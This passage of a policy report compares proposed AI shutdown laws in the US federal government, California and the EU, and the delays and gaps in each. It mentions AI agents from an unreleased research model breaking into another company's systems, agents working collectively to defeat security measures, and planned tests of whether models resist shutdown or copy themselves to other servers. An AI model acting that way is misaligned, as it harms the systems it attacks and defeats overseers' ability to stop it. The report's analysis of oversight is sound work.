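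Most of the attacking agents used a research model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to third parties, which would exclude this model. The bill's text is less clear, because it applies the sales conditions to the company and defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing power behind it. OpenAI would meet those conditions through its released models, so the research model might also be covered. A laboratory that had built a powerful model but sold nothing would not be covered under either reading.

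CISA could remove some of this doubt, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems every year. It has no such power over the definition of a covered incident, so Congress would have to change the testing exclusion, for example by limiting it to tests that stay inside their controlled environment.

Even with better definitions, a shutdown order would have come too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. With 15 days to report, it could have waited until 4 August to tell the government, six days after it shut down the last version of the model. The bill's standing requirement to have working shutdown controls might have helped more, but only if OpenAI's staff had decided to use them.

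The bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January.

### Leaving the decision to companies

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the developer decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request by objecting. Paul feared that an open-ended requirement would cover search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action. The day before, Stanciuc's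 *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) had reported that none of three AI proposals in Congress had a timetable for a vote.

Kennedy's approach avoids giving officials a new power that they might misuse. It would also ensure that a switch exists even if the developer would otherwise not build one. But it does nothing if the developer decides not to use the switch.

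The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on companies even more. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. The accord is voluntary, so a company would face no legal penalty under it for breaking its promises. An auditor could still find that a shutdown procedure does not work, if the company allowed a test.

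### California's backup power

California has moved towards a shutdown power that the state would use only when a company fails to act. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that several of the largest developers had fiercely opposed the bill. Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The reporting requirement covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

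On 18 September, after the summer's attacks by AI agents, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which asked officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The order did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. UA.News' *California Governor Newsom orders study of AI kill switches* reports that Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy saw the order as narrower than the bill Newsom had vetoed, which would have required safeguards before developers began training a model.

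The experts' recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, go much further than the order. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that large developers would have to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. The state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents instead of 15 days. If the 48-hour deadline had applied in July, counting from when OpenAI recognised its own agents, the company would have had to report by 22 July, a week before it found and shut down the last version.

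According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, companies would plan with their cloud providers how to halt training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. An order would stay in force during an appeal, as in the federal bill. The recommendations treat a complete shutdown as a last resort and note that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.

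Outside testing is clearly better than a company's own assurance, but the testers may not be fully independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they keep getting work. The experts suggest that state officials could assign auditors to companies, which would reduce this pressure.

On 23 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked the legislature to pass an AI safety bill within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators were due back on 7 December. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has also promised to pursue "real shutdown authority".

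Congress could still limit what California can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would bar states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. That could remove the 48-hour deadline. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to set a minimum that states may exceed.

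### The overseer's stop button in Europe

The EU AI Act gives the power to order a shutdown first to the organisation that uses the system. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can override or reverse the output, and can bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. These people must also be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

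These duties do not yet apply. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that issues refunds would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decides which customers can buy on credit probably would.

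Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to stop the system and understand it well enough to know when to intervene. This would be difficult to achieve in a supervision chain. A provider could give the person in charge of the payment software a clear screen, training and a stop button, and she would still see only 2% of what her agents do.

### Rules for one system and work by many

Articles 12 and 14 describe a single AI system and the people assigned to oversee it. A supplier that sells the payment firm the whole chain could treat it as one system, with a common log and a stop button for all 111 agents. If the firm combines agents from several suppliers, each supplier could keep complete logs of its own agents while nobody records handoffs between agents from different suppliers.

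The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention agents that act together either, but this matters less when they share a model, because halting the model halts every agent that depends on it. But each order goes to one company, so if the payment firm followed the advice to use different models for its workers and supervisors, halting both models could take separate orders to two developers. The bill also does not require anyone to list the running agents or cancel work they have already handed to ordinary programs.

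Kennedy describes his proposal as a switch in each advanced model. California comes closest to addressing groups of agents. The preamble to Newsom's order refers to agents that work "at times collectively" to defeat security measures, and the experts' plan involves the cloud providers whose machines run such agents. Computer Weekly reports that a proposed amendment to a UK cybersecurity bill would let the government turn off data centres as well as AI models in a dire emergency.

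### What opponents say, and how the sponsors answer

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes the broadest case against the federal bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is "very unlikely" to use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyberattack, and more likely to use it wrongly or create new problems. He also expects companies to do only what the rules demand and stop competing on safety.

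Reason adds that the bill looks like a knee-jerk reaction to one incident, but the date on the sponsors' copy counts against this. Thierer's doubt about speed is better supported by how the July attack unfolded. The power to order a shutdown would be more useful in a slower emergency, or one in which a company disputes that anything is wrong. The strength of Thierer's worry about minimum standards depends on how much companies do now. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law yet guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their systems at all, so even a low standard could be an improvement.

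A shutdown order could hurt businesses that had done nothing wrong. The maker of Paul's prescription software, for example, would probably earn too little from AI to fall under Lieu's bill, but its software would still fail if the government halted the model behind it. To limit such harm, the bill asks CISA to consider backup systems, gradual measures and the risk to critical infrastructure. CISA only has to consider them, so a hospital could not count on a backup unless the final rules required one.

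A shutdown could also hurt the people who defend computer networks. After the July attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender", though he was not discussing the bill. If defenders and attackers were using the same model, an order to halt it would stop both from using it. The developer could avoid this by suspending the attackers' accounts instead, if it could identify them.

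Lieu answered calls for delay by telling CNBC on 6 August that Congress must finish the bill this year because advanced models are already breaking into other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In November he asked the industry whether it would rather have one federal rule or 50 state ones. Neither reply addresses deliberate misuse by a government. The bill limits an order to action proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary is the first to judge what is proportionate. The report to Congress and any court review come only after the order.

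California's plan reduces the opportunity for misuse by letting the company act first. According to Saxena, the state could step in only if the danger was imminent and the developer was unable or unwilling to contain it. The federal bill has no such condition, and adding one would make it harder for an official to shut down a company that was already dealing with the problem. The condition could also cause delay if the company and the government disagreed about whether the danger was under control. Giving the company a short deadline to prove that it was, like the 30 minutes OpenAI now gives its own staff, would limit the delay.
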